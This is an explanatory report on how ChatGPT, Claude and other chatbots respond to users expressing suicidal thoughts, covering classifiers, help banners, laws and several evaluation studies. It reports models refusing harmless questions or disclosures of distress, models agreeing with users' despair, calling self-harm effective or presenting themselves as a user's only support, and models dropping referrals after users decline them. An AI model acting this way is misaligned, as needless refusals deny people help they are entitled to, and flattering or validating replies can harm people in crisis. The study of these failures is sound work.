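OpenAI's policy is not to refer self-harm cases to the police. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) contrasted this with the duty of a human therapist, who would have to report that a client was a danger to herself. LAist describes the therapist's duty more narrowly, saying that licensed psychotherapists don't always have to report self-harm but must intervene if a client is at immediate risk.

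The comparison with therapists is limited because a therapist usually knows the client's name and has spent time with them, while OpenAI may have only an account and some text. Sam Altman has suggested that the company could go further for minors, calling it "reasonable" to alert authorities when they express suicidal intent, according to ConsumerAffairs' *OpenAI adds new safeguards to ChatGPT amid rising mental-health concerns*. For adults, the published steps of Trusted Contact end with a message to a friend or relative, and ChatGPT may encourage the user to call emergency services.

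### How many alarms would be false

OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week, or 1,500 in every million, have conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent". OpenAI hasn't published the sensitivity and specificity of its detector, so this example uses those of a very good one, 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity.

The detector would flag 1,350 of the 1,500 people (90%) and miss 150. It would also flag 9,985 of the other 998,500 people (1%).

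| | Shows signs of planning or intent | Doesn't | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 1,350 | 9,985 | 11,335 |
| **Not flagged** | 150 | 988,515 | 988,665 |
| **Total** | 1,500 | 998,500 | 1,000,000 |

Only about 12% of the detector's flags would be right. OpenAI describes the same problem in a footnote to its October 2025 report, where it compares the problem to screening for a rare disease and writes that it has to tolerate some false positives to detect a useful share of the unsafe conversations.

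Improving the detector's specificity would help more than improving its sensitivity. Raising sensitivity from 90% to 100% would find the remaining 150 people, but only about 13% of flags would be correct. Raising specificity from 99% to 99.9% would cut the false flags to about 1,000 and make 57% of flags correct.

OpenAI's 0.15% estimate is uncertain for the same reason. A detector with 99% specificity would flag more than 1% of users, several times that estimate. If 0.15% was the share of users the system flagged, its specificity must have been at least 99.85%, because otherwise false positives alone would have exceeded 0.15% of users. OpenAI may instead have corrected for errors or checked a sample by hand. It says only that the figure is its best estimate and could change materially.

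The estimate counts only explicit signs of planning or intent, so the other 9,985 people would include some with a passive wish to be dead, who might welcome a helpline number. Clinical scales predict suicide attempts poorly, so even a correct flag means only that someone expressed planning or intent, not that they will act on it.

Whether a 12% hit rate is good enough depends on what the flag triggers. Let *b* be the average benefit of acting on a correct flag, and *c* the average harm of acting on a wrong one. Acting does more good than harm if:

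1,350 × *b* > 9,985 × *c*

So the benefit to someone correctly flagged has to be at least 7.4 times the harm to someone wrongly flagged.

A banner easily passes this test, because the student stressed about exams loses only a second or two and a person planning suicide may find a number to call. Banners do more harm if they appear so often that people stop reading them, but an operator could use a much worse detector than this one before the harm outweighed the benefit.

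If the flag triggers a refusal to discuss the subject, 9,985 people don't get an answer. The 1,350 may be worse off too, because the chatbot stops talking to them when they disclose something. If *b* is negative, the test fails at any level of accuracy, and a better detector would only make the harm more precisely targeted. Refusing only to give instructions is different, because it protects the 1,350, and most of the others never asked for instructions.

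An alert to a parent could do much more good and much more harm. It could bring an adult in time to help, but it could also reveal a teenager's private life to a parent who responds with anger, or lead the teenager to stop confiding in anyone. An apology wouldn't undo either harm. With more than seven wrong alerts for each right one, automatic messages to parents would be very hard to defend.

Human review increases the share of alerts that are correct. Suppose reviewers pass on 90% of the correct flags and dismiss 95% of the false ones. They would send 1,215 correct alerts and about 500 wrong ones, so 71% would be correct. But the detector and reviewers together would miss 285 of the 1,500 people, almost twice as many as the detector alone. The reviewers' rates, like the detector's, are hypothetical. Parental alerts also cover only teenagers with linked accounts, who may show such signs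 more or less often than users overall.

A service with 100 million weekly users would produce about 1.1 million of these flags a week, and reviewing them at five minutes each would take about 2,400 people working full time. OpenAI's small Trusted Contact team couldn't meet its one-hour target at that volume. The company must be sending the team far fewer cases, by using a higher threshold, limiting review to enrolled users, or both. Outsiders can't tell how OpenAI has weighed wrong alerts against missed cases without knowing the thresholds or the number of alerts.

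### Which changes the law can explain

OpenAI made most of the main changes before either California or New York required crisis protocols. It announced its routing plan on September 2, tested routing later that month and updated the model on October 3. According to AGORA's *California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)* (2025), California enacted its law on October 13, and New York's was the first of the two to take effect, in November.

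The laws could still have influenced the changes despite that order of events. SB 243 had been before the legislature since January 2025, so OpenAI had plenty of time to anticipate it. But the September plan came a week after the Raine suit, which is a more obvious reason for it, and OpenAI said the work was already under way. Its October report cites neither law and gives the company's principles and its clinicians' advice as the basis for the changes.

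The content of the changes is better evidence of whether the laws prompted them than their timing. An operator could satisfy the duty to refer with a classifier and a banner. Neither law requires a company to have psychiatrists write model replies, to reward indirect helpfulness or to route messages to a slower model. In May 2026, after both duties had begun, OpenAI announced Trusted Contact and notes carried between conversations. But these features go beyond the duties, and neither announcement mentions a legal requirement.

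For teenagers, the product also had some influence on the law. When OpenAI urged California's governor to sign SB 1119, the state's 2026 law for children, it wrote that the bill "builds on youth safety measures" the company had already supported, including through its products. A company has an interest in a law that requires what it already does, because its rivals then have to bear the same cost.

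OpenAI can withdraw Trusted Contact or retrain the model to a different taxonomy whenever it likes, but if ChatGPT counts as a companion chatbot under the California and New York laws, the company must keep referring suicidal users to a crisis service.

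## How Anthropic combines a classifier, a help banner and training in Claude

On claude.ai, Anthropic's public chat service, a suicidal user can get a helpline number even if the model's reply never mentions one, because a separate classifier triggers a banner that shows the number. Anthropic described this arrangement in December 2025, shortly before California's law took effect, and published detailed test results for the model but not for the classifier.

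### A message on claude.ai

If a claude.ai user types the remark about wanting everything to be over by Friday, the model receives it with the system prompt and the earlier conversation, and writes a reply. Anthropic has trained the model with reinforcement learning, using human feedback on how Claude should behave and data based on the company's own idea of Claude's character. In-house experts advise on sensitive conversations. Anthropic wants the reply to show care and point the user towards human support, such as a friend, a relative or a helpline. Anthropic's account doesn't give a formula for the reward, but OpenAI's paper on safe completions does.

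The classifier scans the same conversation. If it flags the remark, claude.ai shows the banner, which offers ways to call a helpline or chat with a trained person. ThroughLine, which also supplies Pi's crisis resources, maintains the list of verified services in more than 170 countries. The banner shows services for the user's location, such as Samaritans in Britain or 988 in the United States.

The banner's safety plan comes from Koko, a nonprofit that makes free mental health tools. According to Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude*, the plan takes about five minutes to make, and neither Koko nor the helplines receive anything from the user's conversations. That protects privacy, but unlike in a warm handoff, a user who calls has to explain everything again.

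A user who finds the banner irrelevant can dismiss it. Anthropic writes that it would "rather offer support when it's not needed" than miss someone, which suggests a low threshold for showing the banner.

### When the banner and the reply disagree

The banner's text is fixed, so the banner still works when the model fails, for example by playing along with a user's despair after hours of role-play. The model can also suggest a helpline when the classifier misses signs of a crisis.

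This second chance helps most when the classifier and the model miss different people. Suppose the classifier misses 10% of people who express suicidal thoughts, and the model fails to suggest help to 10% of them. If the errors are unrelated, only 1% of these people get neither the banner nor a suggestion from the model. If both miss the same euphemisms, the share could be as high as 10%. In the Raine family's account of ChatGPT, the errors differed, because only the main model recognised what Adam's last photograph showed.

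The banner and the reply can also contradict each other. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that, before the model's release in September 2026, Anthropic's experts found that it sometimes validated users' fears about seeking help and mildly amplified their bad experiences with crisis services. A user could see a panel recommending a helpline next to a reply that makes helplines sound worse. Some of those fears are reasonable, given how crisis lines use emergency dispatch, and dismissing them would be dishonest. The experts found such statements only in replies that also directed the user to human support, so the contradiction was fairly mild.

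Anthropic tells users on its help page that helplines generally don't contact anyone else, except when there is an immediate, serious risk. Fable 5.1 was consistent with this and didn't promise that a call would never bring emergency services.

A less obvious conflict arises if the classifier flags the Friday remark as suicidal but the model responds to it as exam stress. A student who is only worried about exams loses nothing. A suicidal user, however, gets a crisis banner alongside cheerful revision tips, and may conclude that the banner is automatic and nobody has understood. Anthropic's descriptions of the banner don't mention telling the model when the banner appears. If the model isn't told, it can't refer to the banner or offer to help the user make the call.

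After the banner appears, it does not appear again for about two hours. This avoids the repetition that leads people to ignore warnings, but someone who mentions a wish to be dead at eight o'clock and a suicide plan at nine gets only one banner. If claude.ai counts as a companion chatbot, a strict reading of California's SB 243 would require a referral for the second remark too, and the model would have to provide it. The pause also lowers any count of referrals based on banners.

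### Guidance for the model instead of a script

Claude follows guidance but chooses its own words, unlike the banner, which uses fixed text. Claude.ai's system prompt instructs Claude not to suggest substitutes for self-harm that involve physical discomfort. Clinicians disagree about these substitutes, and research hasn't shown that they meaningfully reduce self-harm. Fable 5.1 tended to acknowledge that self-harm can relieve difficult emotions, so Anthropic added another instruction before launching it. That instruction steers Claude away from describing self-harm as effective, even when the user says it is.

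If someone writes that hurting themselves is the only thing that calms them, a fixed script would return the same phone number it gives everyone. Under the guidance, Claude can respond to the distress and ask about suicidal thoughts, so long as it doesn't agree that self-harm works. This flexibility also means Claude may get it wrong, and Anthropic found that the added language only partly fixed the problem.

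Anthropic trains Claude towards the values in a public document called Claude's constitution. Under the January 2026 version, Claude should point users to emergency services or basic safety information when a life is at risk, whatever the operator's instructions. Anthropic also argues in the document against training a model to recommend professional help every time someone raises an emotional subject. It worries that a model trained to follow such a rule even when it doesn't serve the person may learn to put protecting itself first. Techdirt makes a similar complaint about chatbots that recite 988 to limit their makers' liability.

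In its published crisis protocol, Anthropic commits to preventing content that "promotes or facilitates" suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm. California's clause on preventing "suicide content" contains neither verb, so Anthropic has evidently read it narrowly, as allowing a chatbot to discuss suicide but not to encourage or assist it. Under the protocol, Claude should remain supportive while encouraging the user to contact other people.

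The protocol is vaguer on measurement. Its section on "evidence-based methods" mentions in-house expertise, outside partners and established frameworks, but names no clinical scale. According to a later section, when a warning reaches Anthropic outside its automated detection, such as through a report from another user, the company assesses how specific and imminent the risk is. The protocol doesn't say whom, if anyone, Anthropic would then contact.

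Anthropic has also begun working with the International Association for Suicide Prevention, which is gathering advice from clinicians, researchers and people who have had suicidal thoughts. The company plans to use the advice in training, product design and testing.

### Tests on single messages

In Anthropic's simplest tests, the model gets one artificial message with no earlier conversation. Some messages carry clear risk, such as a request for methods from a person in crisis. Others are benign, such as a question about research on suicide prevention. A third group is ambiguous and includes fiction and indirect expressions of distress. For the December 2025 results, Anthropic ran the models without the system prompt to measure the effect of training alone.

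| Model | Appropriate replies to clear risk | Refusals of benign requests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 97.2% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.6% | 0.075% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.7% | 0.075% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 99.3% | 0% |

Between Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5, the failure rate on risky messages fell from 2.8% to 1.4%, while refusals rose from none to fewer than one in a thousand. Anthropic gave no score for the ambiguous group, which includes the Friday remark.

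The two columns are useful together because a model can do well on either one, but not both, without learning to tell dangerous requests from reasonable ones. If it refused every message mentioning suicide, it would never supply a method, but it would also fail every student and bereaved relative who asked a reasonable question. Answering everything would avoid those refusals but would mean giving methods to people who asked for them.

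The September 2026 card reports the same pair of rates on messages in seven languages, with and without claude.ai's system prompt. The "harmless" rate is how often replies to risky messages didn't facilitate harm.

| Model | Harmless, no system prompt | Refused benign, no system prompt | Harmless, claude.ai | Refused benign, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 99.30% | 0% | 100% | 0.45% |
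| Opus 5 | 99.28% | 0.09% | 100% | 0.45% |
| Sonnet 5 | 98.80% | 0.15% | 99.82% | 0.45% |
| Fable 5 | 99.34% | 0% | 99.91% | 0.43% |

The system prompt makes every model safer and a little more likely to refuse. For Fable 5.1, it prevents about 70 harmful replies in every 10,000 risky messages and adds about 45 refusals in every 10,000 benign ones. Benign messages are probably much more common, and if they outnumber risky ones ten to one, the prompt causes roughly six needless refusals for each harmful reply it prevents. That still looks worthwhile when the harmful reply might contain a method.

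Even together, the rates leave a lot out. A curt "I can't help with that" counts as harmless under this definition, though it's a poor answer to someone in despair. The refusal rate covers only replies in which the model declined to engage, so a useful answer buried under warnings doesn't count as a refusal. The rate also excludes banners, so the novelist who gets one isn't counted.

### Tests on simulated conversations

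Claude does much worse in tests that last more than one message. In December 2025, Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of multi-turn scenarios and Sonnet 4.5 in 78%, up from 56% for Opus 4.1. The test checked whether Claude asked clarifying questions, offered resources without being overbearing, and avoided both refusing too much and revealing too much. Anthropic attributes the gain partly to newer models' ability to acknowledge a user's beliefs without reinforcing them.

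For the September card, policy experts at Anthropic specified a user's persona, aims and tactics, and Claude Opus 4.6 played that user. The tested model passed only if it behaved appropriately throughout the conversation.

| Model | No system prompt | claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 60% (± 14) | 94% (± 7) |
| Opus 5 | 69% (± 9) | 90% (± 9) |
| Sonnet 5 | 63% (± 10) | 90% (± 6) |
| Fable 5 | 58% (± 14) | 100% |
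| Mythos 5 | 54% (± 14) | Not available |

If a conversation had ten replies and each had an independent 95% chance of being appropriate, about 60% of conversations would pass. A score of 60% therefore doesn't mean that 40% of replies were bad. These scores also can't be compared with OpenAI's results for simulated conversations, because those count individual replies.

The samples also seem to be small. If the ± 14 points are an ordinary 95% margin, each sample had about 50 conversations. Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards, scored 58% and 54% without a system prompt, so a gap of a few points is weak evidence of a real difference. Fable 5 scored perfectly on claude.ai, but its true failure rate there could still be as high as about 6%.

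The system prompt raised Fable 5.1's score from 60% to 94%, a gain much too large to be noise. Some of it may come from fitting the prompt to the test, because Anthropic revised the prompt after its experts had found the model's weaknesses, and new scenarios might expose others. I would still be surprised if fitting explained most of the gain.

Companies that build their own apps on Claude start closer to the left-hand column, and Anthropic encourages them to add comparable safeguards. A companion app running on Fable 5.1 could therefore handle suicidal users much worse than claude.ai does with the same model.

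Training hasn't yet closed that gap. In June 2026, after patching Fable 5 and Mythos 5 through the system prompt, Anthropic wrote that it was also working on the problem in training for future models. Three months later, the new model scored 60% without the prompt, compared with 54% for Mythos 5, a difference well within the margins of error.

The experts who read the transcripts noticed some progress. Fable 5.1 was more likely than Mythos 5 to ask users directly whether they were having suicidal thoughts, as crisis counsellors do, and to distinguish those thoughts from urges to self-harm without wanting to die. It also suggested the disputed substitutes for self-harm less often.

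Judging by the published summaries, later releases have made little difference. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, which was released three weeks after Fable 5.1, describes the model's mental health results as comparable to those of Opus 5. In November, Anthropic replaced Fable 5.1 with an upgraded model. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents the upgrade mainly as an advance in areas like coding, reasoning and vision.

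Comparing scores across a longer period is risky. Anthropic changed its tests between December 2025, when Opus 4.5 scored 86%, and the September card, in which Opus 5 scored 69%, so the lower score may not mean that the model got worse. Such changes can have a large effect. *Section 8*, an outside summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, attributes that model's improvement over Opus 4.6, from 64% to 94%, to updated graders.

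### Tests that continue real conversations

In its third test, Anthropic had newer models continue conversations that had already gone wrong, a technique called prefilling. These were real conversations about mental health struggles, suicide or self-harm that users had shared anonymously through the Feedback button. The model processes the earlier replies as its own and tends to stay consistent with them, which makes it harder to write a good reply after bad ones.

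Anthropic reports that Opus 4.1 replied appropriately in only 36% of these conversations, compared with 73% for Sonnet 4.5 and 91% for Opus 4.5. This test comes closest of the three to the failure that OpenAI acknowledged after Adam Raine's death, in which safeguards weakened as a conversation grew longer. The improvement is good evidence that training can teach a model to change course.

This test doesn't measure how often Claude fails in ordinary use, because its conversations came from older models that sometimes handled them badly, and only from users who chose to send feedback. The September card's self-harm results don't include the test, so it's unclear from them whether newer models recover as well as Opus 4.5 did.

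Anthropic used the same technique to test sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Opus 4.5 corrected course only 10% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 16.5% and Haiku 4.5 37%. The company hadn't selected these conversations for bad replies, so many may have needed no correction. Anthropic also sees a trade-off between warmth and pushback, and its testers sometimes found Haiku's pushback excessive. Both warmth and pushback matter for someone in despair, because a warm model that agrees that nothing will improve can do harm without mentioning a suicide method.

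### Who grades the answers, and what is missing

Anthropic wrote the scenarios and rubrics, one of its models simulated the users, and its staff reviewed the transcripts. Its accounts of the self-harm tests don't specify whether people or software assigned the scores. In the sycophancy audit, a Claude model judged the conversations and people spot-checked its judgments. Outsiders have begun to check some of this. Anthropic and other developers gave Transluce, an independent evaluator, privileged access to compare their models with the apps built on them.

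None of the scores covers the whole system a claude.ai user encounters. The September tests ran without the additional safeguards that Anthropic applies in production, and the company's descriptions of the self-harm classifier don't include its sensitivity, specificity or threshold. The published figures show that Fable 5.1 refused 0.45% of benign messages about self-harm on claude.ai, but not how many benign conversations triggered the banner or how many suicidal users never saw it.

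Anthropic could estimate the help banner's false positives with a method it has already used on its cybersecurity classifier. To check how often that classifier blocked legitimate work, the company sampled real traffic, had a language model pick out the purely defensive sessions, and measured how many of them the classifier stopped. It could similarly measure how often the banner appears in ordinary conversations about exams, novels and grief.

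Measuring missed cases would take more work. If suicidal planning or intent is as rare on claude.ai as OpenAI estimates it is on ChatGPT, a random sample of 10,000 weekly users would include only about 15 people who showed it, too few to estimate reliably what share of them the classifier catches. Anthropic could get a better estimate with the same effort by oversampling conversations that scored just below the threshold and weighting the results to match overall traffic.

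## Independent tests of dangerous answers and needless refusals

A company that tests its own chatbot chooses the questions, the grader and the pass mark. Outside researchers choose these independently, and several groups have given the same prompts to competing companies' chatbots. They usually test models through the programming interface that developers use to build apps, so their results leave out most of what a consumer app adds, such as banners, classifiers and the operator's system prompt.

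### Dangerous answers

One of the best-known early tests came from Ryan McBain, a policy researcher at RAND, and colleagues. They wrote 30 questions related to suicide and asked clinicians to rate how likely an answer to each was to help someone act on suicidal thoughts, according to Euronews (2025). 404 Media reports that in October 2024 they put every question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times each, which produced 9,000 answers. Two team members then coded each answer as direct, if it gave specific information, or not direct.

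ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all declined the very-high-risk questions every time. ChatGPT and Claude always directly answered the very-low-risk ones, such as questions about suicide statistics, but Gemini did so only 25% of the time, according to PsyPost. Answers to the questions in between varied widely by question and by chatbot. Directness is a crude measure for these middle questions because the same answer could help a nurse and endanger someone in despair.

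These results are out of date. The review *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* lists the models as GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all of which have much newer successors.

Later tests suggest that blatant failures have become rarer. Transluce, an evaluator given privileged access by Anthropic and other developers, simulated more than 50,000 conversations between dozens of models and users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. The leading models were far less likely than earlier versions to encourage suicide explicitly, according to Axios' *Study* (2026). In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) scored nine chatbots over 810 simulated conversations with users who had conditions such as depression. Newer versions generally behaved better than older ones from the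 same company, though xAI's Grok was an exception.

### Risk that the user doesn't state

Models do worse when they have to infer a user's distress. Most models Transluce tested were too willing to help with farewell notes and fiction about suicide, even when they had good reason to notice the simulated user's distress. Sarah Schwettmann, Transluce's chief scientist, told Axios that models "aren't great at detecting that" and do what the user asks anyway. Models improved most where the crisis was clear and direct, according to Jordan News' *A Concerning Gap in AI Chatbots*. Refusing every such request would stop the dangerous help but also turn away novelists. A model that first asks whom the note is for has a better chance of distinguishing a novelist from a user in distress.

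*K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) measured whether models try to find out more about a person's risk. Software played 200 fictional patients in conversations of up to 20 turns, and 160 of the patients faced some mix of suicide, self-harm, domestic violence and substance misuse. The team tested 33 models in 125 configurations of prompts and settings. Clinical judgement scores averaged 99.8 out of 100, so that measure now barely separates the models. Scores for exploring risk, which includes asking how immediate the danger is and what protects the person, averaged 79.9 and ranged from 22.1 to 93.1. Some models therefore sound supportive but don't ask the questions that would show how much danger the person is in.

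Claude Fable 5 scored highest on the two measures combined, with 96.1, and the weakest configuration scored 52.4. One lead author works at the company Kivira Health, and another author has since joined OpenAI, whose models were among those tested.

In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on real posts instead of simulated patients, using 1,504 posts from a Reddit forum for people with suicidal thoughts and 1,743 from two other collections. A language model checked each reply for 29 possible faults. On the Reddit posts, the share of replies with at least one fault ranged from 17.8% for the best model to 63.9% for the worst. The main problem was inattention to what the person had disclosed.

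The team then gave the models labels for the suicidal themes that a classifier had found in each Reddit post. The models refused less often, but four of the eight gave significantly more faulty replies and none gave significantly fewer. A protocol developed with clinicians told the models how to acknowledge the disclosure, check on immediate safety and suggest support. It significantly reduced faulty replies in 22 of 24 comparisons. With both the labels and the protocol, 1.9% to 3.3% of replies to the Reddit posts were faulty.

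Some operators have their classifiers add instructions to the system prompt. These results suggest that those instructions should tell the model how to reply, since telling it only that the user is suicidal may make the reply worse. However, the same team adapted the list of faults and wrote the protocol, so the protocol may partly have taught the models to pass the test.

Vowels and colleagues found much less benefit from a therapeutic prompt, which raised the combined score by only 0.11 points on average and lowered it in 37 of 61 comparisons. The largest gains were among weak models. Goel and colleagues tested mostly small models, which probably explains much of the difference. Their protocol was also written specifically for this kind of disclosure.

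### Missing and wrong phone numbers

A referral does little good if the number doesn't work in the user's country. Pichowicz, Kotas and Piotrowski tested 29 mental health chatbots with a fixed series of prompts, based on the Columbia scale, that expressed increasing suicidal risk. None met the researchers' standard for an adequate response. Fifteen met a relaxed standard, and the other 14 met neither.

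The most common error was a wrong emergency number, Pichowicz told Science in Poland. Many of the apps listed US numbers if the user gave no location. Even after the user entered a country, only slightly more than half gave the correct local number.

In *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots*, only three of seven older chatbots gave a specific phone number to call in an emergency. General-purpose models now rarely fail this way. Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) tested 17 chatbots in September 2026 for *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, and 99.8% of first referrals named a specific resource.

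The researchers ran that test in English from Virginia and didn't measure whether the resource suited the user's location, so the results can't show that chatbots now give the right number to someone in Poland. One reply from Claude Opus 5 gave crisis lines for the United States and Britain and a website for finding help elsewhere, which is sensible when the model doesn't know where the user is. A banner that uses the person's location, like the one on claude.ai, should do better.

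Telling a model about the risk can also lead it to recommend the wrong services. When Goel and colleagues told Google's Gemma-3-27B that a set of posts from X concerned self-harm, the share of replies with inaccurate information, such as irrelevant or unreliable support services, rose from 13.6% to 63.2%.

### Refusing harmless questions

Researchers measure over-refusal with harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones. XSTest, an early benchmark by Paul Röttger and colleagues, has 250 safe prompts, such as a programmer's question about how to kill a Python process. It also has 200 unsafe prompts to catch models that answer everything. In 2024, OR-Bench used language models to write far more harmless prompts that look dangerous.

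A newer design, used in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026), grades 300 requests on ten topics, including self-harm, at five levels from clearly safe to clearly harmful. Each request has two paraphrases. Researchers can therefore see at what level a model starts refusing and whether rewording a request is enough to make it refuse.

The design is good, but the self-harm part is small. Each topic has only ten requests at the two safest levels. Ten requests can't cover statistics, medicines, bereavement and fiction in much depth, and refusing one of them would change the rate by ten percentage points. The study also counts a partly helpful answer as compliance.

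Conversation tests don't fill this gap, because few of their simulated users are free of risk. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) describes a test from the mental health company Spring Health. Software plays 100 characters in two conversations each, with a recommended limit of 30 turns. A language model then answers up to 35 questions about each conversation. The team tested leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. The rubric rates missing a sign of risk as having "high potential for harm", but flagging a clearly harmless remark as only "suboptimal".

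Only ten of the 100 characters have no suicide risk, so only 20 conversations can test for false alarms. A chatbot that raised none in those 20 could still have an actual false-alarm rate of about 14%. At that rate, a general-purpose chatbot would give very many needless warnings.

People who write that they want to die often haven't asked for anything, so a benchmark made of requests doesn't cover them. Goel and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal if it declined to engage or offered only a referral or generic text. By that definition, Microsoft's Phi-4-mini refused 20.9% to 28.4% of the disclosures, depending on the collection of posts. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B refused 9.5% to 18.9% and GPT-4o mini 3.3% to 7.0%. The other five models rarely refused. The three that refused more often are all small models from 2024 or early 2025, so the problem may be fading. Anthropic's own tests also show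 very few refusals of benign messages about self-harm.

The team found a likely cause in the models' internal activity. They averaged that activity over ordinary harmful requests, none about self-harm, and over harmless ones, and took the difference between the averages as a "refusal direction". They then measured how far each suicidal post shifted the activity in that direction. The size of the shift predicted which posts the model would refuse, with a score of 0.88 to 0.93 for Llama and 0.73 to 0.90 for Phi, where 0.5 is chance.

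These models thus seem to process some disclosures of suicidal thoughts much as they process requests for something forbidden. If so, training a model to refuse unrelated dangerous requests could make it refuse too often in crisis conversations, even if the developer never trained it to turn away people in distress.

### How refusals and hotline messages feel

*Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 32 people who used chatbots for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals, then interviewed 16 of them. Participants rated example refusals on a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful. Professionals gave an average rating of 4.07 and users 3.64, both close to neutral. The gap between the groups could be due to chance, because the sample was small and the answers varied widely.

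The interviews show why people differed. One user became angry when ChatGPT told him to seek help, but later thought it had done "the right thing". He also lived ten minutes from a hospital and crisis centre. Another avoided 988 partly because she feared a welfare check by the police. When a third remarked that alcohol tired him more as he got older, the chatbot told him to speak to a doctor, which he called "infantilizing".

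The user who feared the police said the first refusals she received had made her feel ashamed. She still preferred a blunt refusal to a gentle change of subject, because she could at least tell that something she wrote had triggered the refusal. The professionals generally supported referring people to human care, but one warned that someone who already felt hopeless might conclude that "even the AI doesn't want to help me".

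The wording of a refusal affects how much it blames the user. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) compares models' refusals across kinds of harm and finds the most empathy and apology in those about suicide and self-harm. But around 40% of these refusals also take a negative stance, which the paper describes as morally judgmental. Users interviewed for the paper preferred messages that attributed the refusal to the system's limits, such as the chatbot saying it was still learning how to discuss the topic.

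*Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025) argues that an abrupt refusal can cause psychological harm and may raise the risk of physical harm. That is plausible, but the paper is conceptual and doesn't measure either effect. Tang and colleagues took their example refusals from news stories and Reddit, where people are more likely to post about bad experiences, and several of the refusals their interviewees described had nothing to do with suicide. Their study is good evidence of the ways a refusal can hurt someone, but it can't show how often that happens.

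### Other languages and slang

A detector can look accurate on average and still fail particular groups. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) tested five moderation systems, ranging from a keyword list to current multilingual models, in eleven languages. The systems had to distinguish messages that did harm from harmless ones that looked harmful. They did worse than native speakers in 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language.

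More capable systems did better in nine of the languages but stayed near chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin letters. Upgrading the model therefore widened the gap between the best-served and worst-served languages.

The researchers also found that if a company reports only false positives, the language in which its system performs worst can look the most fairly treated. For example, a self-harm classifier might have 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity in English, but 10% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity in Arabic. It would raise false alarms about Arabic speakers at a tenth of the English rate, but miss nine out of ten of those at risk. An operator would have to publish both the false positive and false negative rates for each language to show this.

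Slang causes errors within a single language. *SLAyiNG* (2025), a paper on queer slang, cites an earlier test of the toxicity classifier Detoxify on sentences containing reclaimed slurs. Detoxify's F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.59 on speech from outside the community and 0.25 on speech from within it.

Neither study tested self-harm classifiers, and no operator appears to have published its classifier's error rates by language or dialect. Similar errors are likely, though, because people often refer to suicide through idioms and hints that a classifier trained mainly on plain English could miss. *VEILED-SH* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2026) presents a test with 10,003 prompts that express distress indirectly and draw partly on sources from Singapore. Machine-translating an English test is a poor substitute. Belli and colleagues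 advise against doing this with VERA-MH because it can lose the indirect ways people talk about suicide.

### When the user turns down the referral

Many people who see a helpline number don't call it, so a chatbot needs a next step. Nepal and colleagues tested how chatbots handle this in 2,550 scripted conversations, 150 for each chatbot. The user began by expressing a wish to be dead, thoughts of suicide or an intention to act. Whenever the chatbot recommended outside help, the user declined, up to ten times, with lines such as "No thanks, I'd rather keep talking to you." The user then changed the subject to medieval history.

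Every conversation included a referral, nearly always in the first reply. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always dropped the recommendation at the first refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash almost never dropped it.

| Chatbot | Still referring after ten refusals | Referred again after the change of subject | Replies to refusals that asked about safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.3% | 99.3% | 2.0% |
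| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66.0% | 89.3% | 97.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 20.7% | 54.7% | 99.2% |
| ChatGPT's default model | 0% | 34.0% | 98.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 76.0% | 100% |

All these chatbots made the first referral that California's and New York's laws require, so a regulator who checked only for that would see no difference between them. Gemini might even look better than the others in a count of referral notifications if each repetition counted separately, although it hardly ever asked whether the person was safe.

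In all five cases where the researchers tested two versions of a chatbot, the newer version gave up sooner. Average persistence fell most for OpenAI's models, by about half. Chatbots that gave up sooner were also more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support. That is worrying when the script includes the line "you're the only one I can actually talk to", because a good counsellor would try to connect that user with someone else.

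Repeating the number ten times isn't much better, and users who find one generic referral dismissive would probably leave long before the tenth. Asking what puts the person off calling is more useful, but only 173 of the 8,818 replies that urged outside help (2%) did this. If the person fears the police, for example, the chatbot could explain how rarely 988 sends emergency services.

The chatbots responded to severity. Once the subject had changed, they gave another referral in 68.4% of conversations where the user had stated an intention, compared with 40.0% where the user had expressed a passive wish to be dead. But during the refusals, they were only slightly more persistent with users who had stated an intention, and persistence varied much more by chatbot.

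An earlier study, *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (Judd, Vaz and colleagues, 2025), had 43 clinicians and trainees play fictional clients who revealed seven risk factors one at a time. They graded 829 replies from a single open model, OLMo-2-32b. As the signs of risk accumulated, the model became less likely to invite the client to keep talking. By contrast, most of the 2026 chatbots offered to continue the conversation in at least 82.5% of their replies to refusals, but many stopped suggesting anyone else to contact.

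### Who decides what a good answer is

Newer models do better in Transluce's test but persist less in the test by Nepal and colleagues. Both results can be right because the studies measured different things. Researchers also disagree about what a good answer should do.

| Study | Grader | What a good answer does |
|---|---|---|
| Pichowicz and colleagues | The researchers, using fixed criteria | Gives emergency contacts and understands the context |
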